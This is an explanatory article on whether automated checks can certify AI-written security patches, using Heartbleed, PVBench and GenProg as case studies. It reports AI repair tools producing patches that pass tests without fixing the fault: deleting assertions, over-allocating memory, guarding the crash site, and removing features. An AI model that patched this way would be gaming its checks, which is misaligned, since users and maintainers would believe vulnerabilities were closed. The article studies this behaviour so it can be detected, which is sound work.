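# Can automated validation replace human review of AI-written security patches?

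## What a security patch must do and what automatic checks can observe

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, for example to read secret data or take over a machine. A security patch is a change to the program's source code that removes the flaw. In most open-source projects, a maintainer, someone responsible for the code, reads a proposed patch and decides whether to merge it into the official version. In automated validation, a machine builds the patched program, repeats the attack, and runs the project's tests, either before the maintainer's review or instead of it.

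Interest in replacing human review comes from a backlog of reported vulnerabilities. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson write in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) that large language models, AI systems trained on text and code, now find vulnerabilities and write patches at a scale no human team can match. By 22 May 2026, the AI company Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities from its scans of open-source software and knew of patches for 97. Kilian and Ingram explain in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) that Google built its patching pipelines because every new finding adds to maintainers' work.

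### One memory error, from crash report to merged fix

Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, is a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. The encryption protocol, TLS, has an optional feature that lets one side check that the other is still there. The first side sends a "heartbeat" message that contains some content, some padding and a number giving the length of the content. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), the standard for this feature, requires the receiver to send back an exact copy of the content and to silently discard a message whose stated length is too large. OpenSSL's code did not discard such messages. It copied the stated number of bytes even when the message held fewer, and so sent back whatever lay next in memory. OpenSSL's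 advisory (2014) put the exposure at up to 64 kilobytes.

Reading too far in memory often does not crash a program, so a tester can expose the error by building the program with a sanitizer, which is instrumentation that stops the program and reports when a memory or similar error occurs. The tester also needs a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to one part of a larger codebase. Google's tutorial *Finding Heartbleed* combines the two and then uses fuzzing, which means running the program on very many generated inputs. After a while, one input stops the program with the report "heap-buffer-overflow READ", meaning that the program read past the end of a block of memory.

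That input is a proof of concept, which exposes a vulnerability, usually by crashing the program. Neel Mehta of Google Security originally discovered Heartbleed. In a later tutorial, *How Heartbleed could've been found*, Boeck (2015) rediscovered the bug with a fairly simple fuzzing setup and no prior knowledge of heartbeats.

A crash report gives the type of error and the place where it surfaced, but someone still has to work out the fix. Adam Langley and Bodo Moeller prepared the fix for Heartbleed, which OpenSSL's history lists under Henson's name as *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*. The new code first discards any message shorter than 19 bytes, the combined size of the type, the length field and the minimum padding. It then adds the stated content length to those 19 bytes and discards the message if the total exceeds the number of bytes received.

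The reviewer of such a change must first decide whether it removes the cause of the vulnerability. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reviewer reconstructs the cause from the crash report and the behaviour of the proof of concept, then judges whether the patch repairs the defect or only guards the spot where the program crashed. For example, a patch could reject every heartbeat with a stated length above 1,000 bytes. This would stop a proof of concept with a stated length of 60,000, but a message that holds 10 bytes and has a stated length of 900 would still leak memory, because the program still doesn't compare the stated length with the actual length.

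A patch may also leave other routes to the same error open. OpenSSL had the faulty code in two files, one for TLS and one for DTLS, a related protocol for connections that can lose packets. The merged fix changes both. A patch to the TLS file alone would have stopped every proof of concept sent over TLS, but not a variant (a different proof of concept that triggers the same vulnerability) sent over DTLS.

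A patch must also preserve the behaviour that people rely on. A patch that ignored all heartbeats would end the leak but break the feature. One that closed the connection after an over-long message would be safer than the old code but would still depart from the standard, which requires silently ignoring the message.

Finally, the project's maintainers have to want the fix in this form. As a stopgap, OpenSSL suggested that users who could not upgrade at once rebuild the library without heartbeats. Some years later, Levitte permanently removed the feature in *Remove heartbeat support*, after Boeck had argued that it seemed to have no real-world uses. At least one user disagreed, and another participant in the mailing-list thread *DTLS Heartbeat Removed in OpenSSL 1.1.1* also doubted Boeck's claim. Dropping heartbeats was an emergency measure at one time and project policy at another, and a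 reviewer could not have determined which applied by testing the program.

### Two requirements that range over all inputs

The reviewer mostly decides whether a patch removes the vulnerability and preserves intended behaviour. In a 2026 account of its work with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, Anthropic says an AI patching system should verify at least these two things. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) adds that a patch must not introduce new vulnerabilities. This condition falls under the second requirement, since no developer intends to add a vulnerability. The reviewer also decides whether the project wants the fix in this form, which depends only partly on how the program behaves.

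Write S′ for the patched program and X for the set of all inputs it can receive. The requirements are:

- for every x in X, S′ does not commit the error;
- for every x in X, S′ does what its developers intend.

*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions that a working pipeline could apply in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its entrants were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and patch vulnerabilities without human intervention. The patched program must compile, no known proof of vulnerability (the competition's term for a proof of concept) may still trigger a sanitizer, and every test in a given suite must pass. The last two conditions cover finite lists of proofs and tests rather than all of X.

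Even one small feature has far more possible inputs than the tests cover. The length field of a TLS heartbeat can hold 65,536 values and a message can be up to 16,384 bytes long, which makes about a billion combinations of stated and actual length, even before the content varies. A proof of concept tests one of them. The patch is wrong if that input still crashes the program, but if it doesn't, the tester still has to infer from the few inputs tried how the program handles the rest.

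The strength of that argument depends on more than the number of tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, name three factors: which behaviours the tests cover, whether their expected outcomes are right, and the environment in which they run. A test can also execute a changed line without checking what the line produces, so high line coverage is weak evidence that the results were checked.

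### What each kind of check observes

Every check needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an observed behaviour is right or wrong. For a proof of concept, the oracle is the sanitizer, which detects only certain kinds of error. LLVM, the compiler project behind several sanitizers, documents one for memory access errors, one for reads of uninitialised memory, and one for operations that the C and C++ languages leave undefined. A program can show one customer another customer's invoice without any of these errors occurring.

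An expected output is a richer oracle, but a person usually has to supply it. Projects run their existing tests, called a regression suite, to see whether a change broke existing behaviour. Developers who fix a bug often add a post-fix test that checks for the behaviour they intend. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a PoC+ test. For Heartbleed, it might send an over-long heartbeat and check that no reply comes and the connection stays open. Such a test normally arrives with the human fix, so a pipeline that patches a new vulnerability does not have it.

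Fuzzing generates millions of inputs but not the outputs a correct program should produce for them. The system in *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) therefore relies on crashes, discarding a candidate patch when a newly generated input crashes the patched program. Differential testing also works without expected outputs. It runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and examines where they behave differently. A formal check needs no sample inputs because it is a mathematical argument, checked by machine, that code has a stated property for all inputs or for all inputs up to a bound.

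| What the check observes | Checks of this kind | Example for a heartbeat patch | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash or sanitizer report | Rerunning the proof of concept; fuzzing | The over-long message no longer causes a read past the end of memory | Inputs nobody ran; wrong behaviour that no sanitizer detects |
| A known expected output | Regression suite; post-fix test | A valid heartbeat comes back as an exact copy | Behaviour that no test covers; mistakes in the expected outputs |
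| A difference between versions | Differential testing | Old and new versions answer valid heartbeats alike | Faults that both versions share; inputs nobody compared |
| Whether a stated property holds | Formal check | For every stated and actual length, the code stays inside the message | Properties nobody stated; inputs beyond the bound, if there is one |

Differences between versions need particular care in security work because a patch must change some behavior to fix a vulnerability. The patched OpenSSL, for example, must handle over-long heartbeats differently from the old version. A person or a tool has to distinguish the changes that repair the vulnerability from those that cause damage. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about comparing a candidate patch with a reference fix, since two valid implementations may return different permissible results.

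*The History Is the Detector* (2026) uses the potentially misleading name "two-sided differential test" for a sequence in which the proof of concept works on the original program, fails after the patch and works again once the patch is removed. All 23 patches in its trial passed. The sequence links the disappearance of the crash to the patch, but it tests only one known attack. The results come from the patching system's own transcript of its runs, which the researchers did not repeat. They treat the trial as a prototype, not a measure of general correctness.

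### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

A plausible patch passes every automatic check applied to it, whether or not it is correct. A correct patch removes the vulnerability and keeps the behaviour the developers intend. An overfitting patch is plausible but not correct. It passes the tests used to judge it but fails elsewhere, like the invented 1,000-byte limit above. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a cruder example, a patch that suppresses the symptom by removing a critical function.

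Researchers define a correct patch in different ways. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) defines it as one that "fixes and only fixes the bug", while *ComPass* (2026) requires it to be equivalent in meaning to the fix that the developer intended. The second definition is easier to apply because the patch can be compared with the developer's, but a mistake in the developer's patch then becomes part of the standard. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which many developers' patches treated the symptom rather than the cause. Neither definition requires a patch to match the developer's text. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 were written differently from the developers' own.

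A check's false discovery rate is the share of the patches it accepts that are wrong. For example, if an AI system writes 100 correct patches and 100 wrong ones, and the check accepts 90 of the correct patches and 10 of the wrong ones, then 10 of the 100 accepted patches are wrong and the false discovery rate is 10%.

If a weaker system writes 20 correct patches and 180 wrong ones, the same check, at the same rates, passes 18 of each, and the false discovery rate is 50%. If a share *p* of the patches is correct, and the check passes a share *a* of the correct ones and *b* of the wrong ones, the false discovery rate is (1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The rate therefore depends on both the check and the system that wrote the patches. A rate measured on the models of 2025 may be too high or too low for those of late 2026, because better models write more correct patches, but their wrong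 ones may be harder to catch.

Measuring the rate also requires a more reliable method than the check itself. Yu and colleagues ran post-fix tests on patches that had passed the usual checks, and over 40% failed.

### Filtering, ranking and certifying

A project can use the same checks in three ways, and the consequences of an error differ between them. In filtering, the checks throw out bad patches and a person reads the rest. With the first invented system above, the reviewer reads 100 patches instead of 200 and sends 10 back. The checks also throw out 10 good patches without anyone knowing. For an overworked maintainer, halving the reading may well justify that loss.

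Ranking orders the surviving candidates so that the reviewer sees the most promising first. An experimental Google pipeline uses language models to generate fixes, then filters them by testing and selects the best for human review. Pass-or-fail checks are little help in ranking candidates that have all passed. Wang and colleagues compared their own patching system with OpenAI's Codex and could not distinguish the two by rerunning proofs of concept, running test suites or replaying variants from a fuzzer. They then gave experts the plausible patches for 144 bugs that both systems had handled, without saying which system wrote each patch. The experts preferred one system's patch in 68 cases and the other's in 39, and called the remaining 37 equal.

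Certifying means releasing a patch once it passes, without human review. The 10 wrong patches that would take some of a reviewer's time under filtering would instead reach users, who would believe that the hole is closed. Automated validation can replace human review only if it can certify patches, and good results from filtering do not show that it can. Anthropic reports that automatic checks greatly improve its system's patches, but says it cannot guarantee that every patch that passes is good enough to merge immediately. It advises maintainers to examine these patches as they would any outsider's.

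Human review is also imperfect. Wang and colleagues consider expert judgement usually reliable but too laborious for current backlogs. Users remain exposed while a patch waits months for review. An automated pipeline that certifies patches could therefore make some errors and still be worth having, provided that the wrong patches it let through were few enough, and did little enough harm, to compare well with human review and its delays.

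## Rerunning the proof of concept and testing intended behaviour

A typical pipeline first repeats the attack on the patched program. It applies the patch to the source code, builds the program with a sanitizer, runs the proof of concept and looks for a crash. A patch that does not apply cleanly or does not compile fails before the attack starts.

The build must include the sanitizer that reported the original error. Without it, even the unpatched program could pass.

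Automated validation must also distinguish the crash from other ways a program can stop. A good patch often makes the program reject the malicious input and exit with an error code. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, therefore count only crashes caused by the vulnerability. They run each proof of concept ten times because some errors depend on timing and don't appear in every run. Even so, an input that crashes the program in one run out of five has about an 11% chance of causing no crash in ten runs.

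Passing a rerun of the proof of concept shows only that this input no longer triggers the error in this build. Wang and colleagues call checks that replay known inputs "complete but not sound", meaning that correct patches pass them but incorrect ones can too.

A pass is also weaker evidence if the system that wrote the patch could see the proof of concept. Le and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, on 62 bugs in programs written in Go. Without the proof of concept, the model stopped the crash in 43 cases and passed the developers' own tests of intended behaviour in 26. When it could read the proof of concept, a short Go program, it stopped the crash in 59 cases but passed the developers' tests in only 30. Each figure comes from a single run. On 25 bugs in C and C++, where most proofs of concept were unreadable binary files, showing them to the model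 changed neither count. Repair tools normally receive the proof of concept, so they can write a patch to suit it.

### How a patch silences a crash

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes a vulnerability in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. mruby compiles a Ruby program into simpler instructions, then runs them on a virtual machine. The compiler passes up to 14 function arguments one by one, but must pack 15 or more into an array. For one kind of assignment, it used the wrong limit and passed 15 arguments unpacked. Because there were 15, the virtual machine treated a plain value as the address of an array and read memory outside the permitted area.

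The sanitizer's report points to the virtual machine, where the bad read happens. The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. An AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, instead made the virtual machine check that the value is an array before reading it. This stops the proof of concept, but other routines in the virtual machine read their arguments without the new check, and a similar assignment to an array still causes the bad read. Also, if the first of the 15 arguments is an array, the check passes and the program treats that array's contents as the whole argument list. It then computes a wrong result without crashing, which no sanitizer reports.

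Guards of this kind are common. Shen and colleagues studied 81 patches that passed the proof of concept but failed stricter tests, all written by OpenAI's Codex agent running the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Of these, 41 added an incomplete check near the crash. The researchers chose bugs whose cause lies away from the crash, so such guards may fail less often in an ordinary backlog.

Other patches remove the code that crashes. Buttercup, an entrant in DARPA's competition, stopped an overflow in nDPI, a library that identifies types of network traffic. It did so by deleting the whole block that extracts information about TLS connections. Variants of the proof of concept, which the competition collected from many teams, can expose an incomplete guard but not the fault in this patch, because the code they target no longer exists.

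### The same input with an expected answer

A test must check what the program should do instead of crashing if it is to catch a patch that stops the crash but breaks the program. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a bug in PHP, a programming language used for many websites. PHP's `range()` function returns the values from one endpoint to another. For example, `range(1, 3)` returns 1, 2 and 3, and `range('A', 'E')` returns the letters from A to E. A user reported that `range(9.9, '0')` crashed PHP.

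The function treats the ends as either numbers or text, based on a code for each end: 4 for a whole number, 5 for a float (a number with a decimal point), 6 for text, and 7 for a single digit in quotation marks, such as '0', which could be either. If at least one code was 6 or more, the function added the two codes. It treated the ends as numbers if the sum was below 12 and as text otherwise. This worked for a float and a letter (5 + 6) and for a whole number and a quoted digit (4 + 7). But 9.9 and '0' give 5 + 7 = 12, so the function treated both as text. It then used the float as the address of a piece of text and crashed.

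The developers replaced the sum with a check for whether either code is below 6. If so, the function treats both ends as numbers. The patch from an AI repair tool left the faulty sum in place and added two checks just before the function reads the text. These checks stop with an error if either end is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests.

The developers' post-fix test runs the call from the bug report, `range(9.9, '0')`, and adds only a check that the result matches a stored list of ten numbers, from 9.9 down to about 0.9. The developers' version returns this list, but the tool's version fails the test because it stops with the message that the first argument "must be a valid string".

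This answer was publicly available. PHP's *Define proper semantics for range() function*, a proposal adopted 20–0 in June 2023, explains that if either end of the range is a float, PHP converts both to floats and returns a list of floats. PHP.Watch, a PHP documentation site, gives the same rule for the current function.

However, the proposal also made some calls that used to return a list throw errors. For example, `range([5], [8])` used to return a list containing only the number 1, but it has thrown a type error since PHP 8.3 because its arguments are arrays. The code 7 is also PHP's type number for arrays, and Yu and colleagues describe the crash as a clash between a float and an array. PHP should therefore throw an error for an array but not for '0', and a crash report does not distinguish the two cases.

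### Three kinds of post-fix test

Yu and colleagues sort the post-fix tests of 20 open-source projects into three kinds, according to where the test looks for the expected behaviour.

In 11 of the projects, including PHP, the test compares the program's output with a stored copy. For example, one test for libxml2, a library that reads XML files, uses a file with a circular definition. The patched library must print a particular error message that names the definition.

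Four projects are libraries that other programs call, and their tests check the result of each call. For example, the proof of concept for a bug in HDF5, a library for storing scientific data, makes five calls, and the fourth triggers the bug. The post-fix test makes the same calls but requires the fourth to return the failure code.

The other five projects mostly run programs written in another language, so developers can write the check in that language. For example, the Python call `sys.remote_exec(0, None)` used to crash the interpreter. The post-fix test makes this call and a similar one, and passes only if both raise a `TypeError`, Python's standard error for an argument of the wrong type.

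Developers can produce an output test almost mechanically by building the program with the correct patch, running the proof of concept and saving the output as the expected answer. Several projects, including PHP and LLVM, have scripts for this. For the Python kind of test, developers also run the proof of concept on the repaired interpreter, then write down the resulting behaviour.

### How often plausible patches fail these tests

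PVBench, the benchmark that Yu and colleagues published in March 2026, uses post-fix tests to measure how many wrong patches pass the usual checks. The researchers went through ten years of vulnerability reports in the 20 projects and kept 209 vulnerabilities that they could reproduce, whose fixes came with a post-fix test and did not add a new feature. All are in C or C++ code, including 43 from PHP, 33 from the main implementation of Python, and 26 from LLVM. The most common error, with 52 cases, is the null dereference, in which a program tries to use an object that does not exist.

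The researchers tested three repair tools: PatchAgent (which several of them had helped build), San2Patch, and a multi-language version of SWE-Agent, a tool for general programming tasks. They ran each tool with two 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each of the six combinations tried to repair each vulnerability five times, for a total of 1,045 attempts per combination and 6,270 overall.

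Validation had two stages. The first reran the proof of concept and the project's existing tests, as an ordinary pipeline would. The second ran the post-fix tests on every patch that passed the first. The last column below gives the share of those patches that also passed the second stage.

| Tool and model | Passed the proof of concept and existing tests | Of these, failed the post-fix tests | Share that failed |
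|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 350 | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent, GPT-4.1 | 798 | 333 | 41.7% |
| San2Patch, Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 215 | 49.8% |
| San2Patch, GPT-4.1 | 396 | 191 | 48.2% |
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 98 | 32.3% |
| SWE-Agent, GPT-4.1 | 150 | 63 | 42.0% |
| All | 2,952 | 1,250 | 42.3% |

A tool that gets more patches through the first stage does not necessarily produce patches that are more likely to pass the second. With Claude Sonnet 4, PatchAgent got almost three times as many patches through the first stage as SWE-Agent, but a larger share of them failed the second. This may be because SWE-Agent succeeded mainly on easier bugs. The choice of model made little difference for PatchAgent and San2Patch.

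The failures also cluster by vulnerability. Each vulnerability had 30 attempts across the six combinations, and the outcomes were:

- for 14 vulnerabilities (7%), no patch passed even the first stage;
- for 65 (31%), some patches passed the first stage and all of those also passed the second;
- for 59 (28%), some patches passed the first stage but none passed the second;
- for 71 (34%), some of the patches that passed the first stage failed the second.

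The group of 59 is the most troubling for a pipeline that certifies patches. For these vulnerabilities, every candidate that passed the first stage was bad, so it would not have helped to run several tools and trust a patch when they agreed, or to keep generating candidates and pick the best. Yu and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the vulnerability than on the tool or its settings.

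False discovery rates also varied by type of error. They were high for null dereferences and for overflows of the stack, an area of memory for temporary data. The researchers suggest that models have learned a standard remedy for each, a null check or a bounds check, and apply it where the program crashes without looking for the cause. The tools had the most trouble with assertions, statements that stop the program when a condition that should always hold is false, but their plausible patches for these were more reliable than those for other types.

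### Wrong patches that pass every test

The other 1,702 patches passed both stages. Yu and colleagues compared each one with the developers' fix. Every author sorted the patches independently, and they then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

They judged 1,266 patches, or 74%, equivalent to the developers' fix. Another 56 worked but did more computation or used more memory than necessary. In one example, the developers' fix recorded how many list entries the program had filled, while the tool's patch first set every entry to an empty value. A further 208 worked but made it harder to see why the code is correct. Many of these added a check where the program uses bad data, while the developers' fix prevented the bad data from arising.

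The remaining 172 patches (10%) evaded a check instead of fixing the fault, and the researchers consider them incorrect. Some reserved far more memory than the program needed, so that a faulty read or write would land somewhere harmless. Others deleted an assertion, or changed a variable just before it so that the condition would hold. The program then continues in a state its developers had ruled out.

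Adding these 172 patches to the 1,250 that failed the post-fix tests gives 1,422 wrong patches out of 2,952, a false discovery rate of about 48% for the proof of concept and existing tests together. Of the 1,702 patches that the post-fix tests accepted, 172 were wrong, so even a pipeline that had the developers' tests in advance would have released about one wrong patch for every nine correct ones.

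### Whether the tests reject good patches

The 48% figure is correct only if every patch that failed a post-fix test was wrong. Some of these tests are very strict. The one for exiv2, a tool that reads image metadata, requires a return code of 253 and exact wording in both the output and the error message. A patch that rejected the same malicious file with different wording would be just as safe but would fail the test.

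Yu and colleagues assigned each of the 1,250 failures to one of three causes. They found that 680 patches (54%) changed the right place but broke a specification or an established behaviour, as in the PHP example. Another 515 (41%) missed the root cause, and 55 (4%) used poor coding practice. The scheme has no category for acceptable alternatives, so it cannot show how many of the rejections were unfair.

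The evidence is most convincing for the 680 patches, provided that the researchers read the specifications correctly. It is weaker for the 515 patches, because a patch entered this group if it changed a different function from the one changed in the developers' fix. Such a patch can still be sound, and the researchers themselves accepted many late guards among the patches that passed.

Their example for this group is nonetheless a real mistake. Python represents the structure of a program as objects, and according to its documentation, each kind of object must have a list of its parts. If someone deletes the list and then creates an object, Python crashes. The developers changed the code that creates the object to require the list. The tool's patch still let Python create the invalid object and added a null check to the general-purpose function where Python had crashed.

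At least some of the 55 cases of poor practice are dangerous. For example, a patch for LLVM checked for overflow by adding two numbers and testing whether the result had become smaller. In C++ the result of such an overflow is undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens and remove the check.

Unfair rejections would have to be very common to overturn the result. If half of the 1,250 rejections were unfair, the other 625 patches would still be wrong. Adding the 172 that evaded a check gives 797 wrong patches out of the 2,952 that an ordinary pipeline accepted, or 27%.

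Le and colleagues found another way a correct patch can fail evaluation. In Fiber, a Go framework for building websites, an agent fixed the vulnerability correctly and also improved a test. The developers' post-fix test changed the same file. The evaluation program could not combine the two changes, so it recorded a failure without running the test. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run, and the researchers now restore the test files before adding the developers' version. PVBench's manual review of every failure offers some protection, since a reviewer comparing a correct patch with the developers' fix would probably notice the mistake.

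Le and colleagues also warn that some developers' tests may be too narrow, but they found a similar gap on 112 bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. Among patches that stopped the crash, 44% of those from Claude Sonnet 4 failed the developers' tests, as did 33% (33 of 101) of those from the newer Claude Opus 4.7. Two of the three researchers had also worked on PVBench, so the study is more a follow-up than an independent confirmation.

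Shen and colleagues, a separate group, also studied bugs whose cause lies away from the crash, comparing patched programs with carefully checked reference fixes. The three best agents, using 2026 models, stopped the original crash in 97% to 98% of tasks but produced a valid patch in only 57% to 59%.

Both PVBench and the follow-up include only bugs for which the developers wrote a test. Developers may be more likely to write one when the right behaviour is easy to get wrong, in which case the rates would be lower for other bugs. But projects that write such tests probably also have better regression suites, which would catch more bad patches in the first stage. The 48% was measured using particular 2025 tools and models on these 209 vulnerabilities, and it could be quite different for another backlog.

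### Who supplies the expected answer

Better tests would catch many of the patches that the first stage lets through, but a pipeline working on a new vulnerability does not have the developers' post-fix test. The people who wrote the tests in PVBench already knew what the program should do, and the expected output is often a recording of the correctly patched program's output. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the developers' correct patch, so it is mainly suited to evaluating repair tools rather than running inside them. Shen and colleagues report the same limit for their method, since no reference fix exists when an agent patches a new bug.

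A test writer does not always need to see the fix. Someone who read PHP's rules carefully could have worked out the list that `range(9.9, '0')` should return, and someone who read the heartbeat standard could have written a test for Heartbleed. But no general rule determines exiv2's exact error message or its return code of 253. Someone has to choose these for the project before a test can check for them.

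A language model could also write the test. Yu and colleagues leave creating post-fix tests without a known fix to future work. But the model might make the same mistake about the program's intended behaviour in both the test and the patch. For example, it could write the faulty patch above, which makes `range()` reject a float paired with a quoted digit, and then write a test that expects an error. The patch would pass, and the pipeline would report that it had confirmed the intended behaviour.

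## Regression suites, overfitting patches and automatic judges

A pipeline without a post-fix test usually still has the project's regression suite. Each test gives the expected result for one input or short series of steps. The suite is a partial specification, so any program that produces those results passes, whatever it does with other inputs.

Suppose an online shop takes 10% off when a customer buys more than ten of an item. Gift cards should be exempt, but the programmers forgot this. The suite's three tests check that one $10 book costs $10, three cost $30, and twelve $10 gift cards cost $120. The program passes the first two tests and fails the third, because it charges $108 for the gift cards.

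The correct patch exempts gift cards. But deleting the discount, or raising its threshold from ten to twelve or higher, also passes all three tests, because no test covers an order of more than ten books. A tool that tries changes until the tests pass can therefore find many wrong patches and few right ones. A fourth test, in which twelve books cost $108, would catch all these wrong patches. It would not catch a patch that removes the discount only from orders of exactly twelve gift cards.

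The shop's developers could manage without the fourth test, since none of them would delete the discount to fix the gift cards. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about real projects, where a thin test suite may be enough for developers who understand the program and want to repair it, but not for a tool that accepts any patch that passes.

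### GenProg's repairs and their re-examination

Qi and colleagues re-examined GenProg, an early tool for repairing C programs, and two similar tools. GenProg starts with a program, the tests it passes and at least one test it fails. It concentrates on statements that only the failing tests run, and gives a tenth of the weight to statements that passing tests also run. It then makes random edits, either deleting statements or using code copied from elsewhere in the program to replace or insert them. It keeps the versions that pass more tests, swaps edits between them and changes them again, until one version passes every test or time runs out.

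Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, tried GenProg on 105 defects in eight open-source programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They counted a defect as repaired if the patched program passed all the tests. By that measure, they reported that GenProg repaired 55, at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computing time.

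Three years later, Qi and colleagues rebuilt the programs with the 414 patches behind this result and compared their outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 of the patches were plausible, meaning that they gave correct results on all the tests they had supposedly passed. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the patches was plausible.

The fault was in how the test runner identified a pass. For libtiff, a library for TIFF images, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program reported a normal exit, not that it produced the right image. For PHP, the test script was itself written in PHP, and the runner used the patched version of PHP to run it. A bad patch could crash the script, and the runner could then record a pass. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches gave correct outputs on the tests.

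Of the 110 plausible patches, 5 were correct, so the tests had a false discovery rate of about 95% even when run properly. The 5 correct patches fixed 2 of the 105 defects.

Like the deleted discount, most of the wrong patches removed functionality. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 amounted to a single deletion, or to one inserted statement that made the program skip some code. Often only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature let the program pass every test. One patched version of gzip, a compression tool, could no longer decompress ordinary files.

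Some deletions opened security holes. In libtiff, a faulty check against integer overflow (a number growing too large for the space reserved for it) raised an error when it shouldn't have. One test triggered this false error, but none tested whether the check stopped a real overflow. GenProg's patches removed the check, which reintroduced CVE-2006-2025, a vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code of their choice.

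Deleting code is sometimes the correct fix. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) shows a patch for PHP's `substr_compare` function that removes the same condition PHP's developers removed in their own fix. This defect is one of the two for which GenProg found a correct patch. A filter that rejected every deletion would have rejected that patch too.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality, to see how much of GenProg's success came from deletion. Kali removes statements, makes functions return early, or forces a condition to be always true or always false. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2.

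They also fixed the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After they added a test against each one, it produced no patches. The better tests filtered out wrong patches but did not lead GenProg to a correct one. One reason may be that GenProg could rarely have built the correct patch from the statements it copies.

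### How rare correct patches are

The wrong patches in GenProg's record are easy to recognise once someone reads them. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) sought a measure that didn't depend on a reader's opinion. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a first course in C. For each assignment, the instructor wrote one set of tests from the requirements, and a tool independently generated another to cover every branch of a model solution. The researchers gave GenProg only the instructor's tests, then ran the generated tests on its patches.

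All of these patches passed the instructor's tests, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. TrpAutoRepair, a related tool that makes a single random edit, had the same median. Both tools did better when given more of the instructor's tests. TrpAutoRepair did the most harm to programs that already passed most tests, often leaving them worse than before. A mature program with one vulnerability would also pass most of its tests, although the student programs were tiny, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines.

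The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves, and their fixes often failed the held-out tests. The tools did no worse than the students. Professional maintainers, who know their own code, may do much better than beginners.

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, asked why wrong patches are so common. They studied two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, on the GenProg benchmark. They excluded 36 of its 105 defects because these were deliberate changes to what the programs did. For the remaining 69, they listed the patches each tool could construct under 16 settings.

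No setting contained a correct patch for 45 of the 69 defects. Another 15 had at most one correct patch in any setting, and none of the 69 had more than four. Wrong patches that passed all the tests were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times.

PHP was the exception, with only tens of plausible patches for each correct one. It had 8,471 tests in the benchmark, and none of the other seven programs had more than 773. A large suite therefore helps a good deal, but even with PHP's suite, only a small minority of plausible patches were correct.

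Letting the tools build a wider range of patches meant that the range included correct patches for more defects, but the tools often found fewer correct patches. The extra candidates took time to test, and more wrong patches passed the tests before the search reached a correct one. The same trade-off applies to any pipeline that generates many candidates and keeps the first one that passes.

### Whether language models overfit less

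Long and Rinard's results also provide the best argument for expecting language models to do better. SPR and Prophet could construct a correct patch for 19 of the defects under their standard settings. SPR tried its candidates in an order its designers set by hand, and the first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 defects. Prophet ordered its candidates by their similarity to successful human patches, and the first to pass was correct for 15. Knowledge of how people repair code helped Prophet choose correct patches where the tests could not distinguish them from incorrect ones.

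A language model can draw on far more of this knowledge. It was trained on a great deal of code, can use the bug report, and proposes a handful of patches rather than thousands of random edits. In the shop example, a model given a bug report with the words "gift cards should be exempt" would be unlikely to delete the discount.

However, the survey *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) argues that because a model can write any patch, it can also produce a wider range of plausible wrong ones. GenProg could only rearrange existing statements, whereas a model can write a special case that fits the failing test and looks sensible.

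*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes such a patch by Claude for a Java charting library. The program crashed when copying an empty data series. The correct fix changes how the program copies any series, but Claude's patch added a special case for empty ones and left the faulty method in place. Overfitting patches made up about 16% of the faulty repairs in that study, so the developers' tests caught most of the others.

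*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It uses plausible patches for bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java programs, along with human judgements of which patches were correct. Ten older tools produced 819 distinct patches, of which 690 (84%) were overfitting. RepairLLaMA, a language model further trained on bug fixes, produced 170 patches for some of the same bugs, and 107 (63%) were overfitting. RepairLLaMA also found a correct patch for 42 of the 50 bugs for which it had a plausible one, while the older tools together did so for 45 of their 92.

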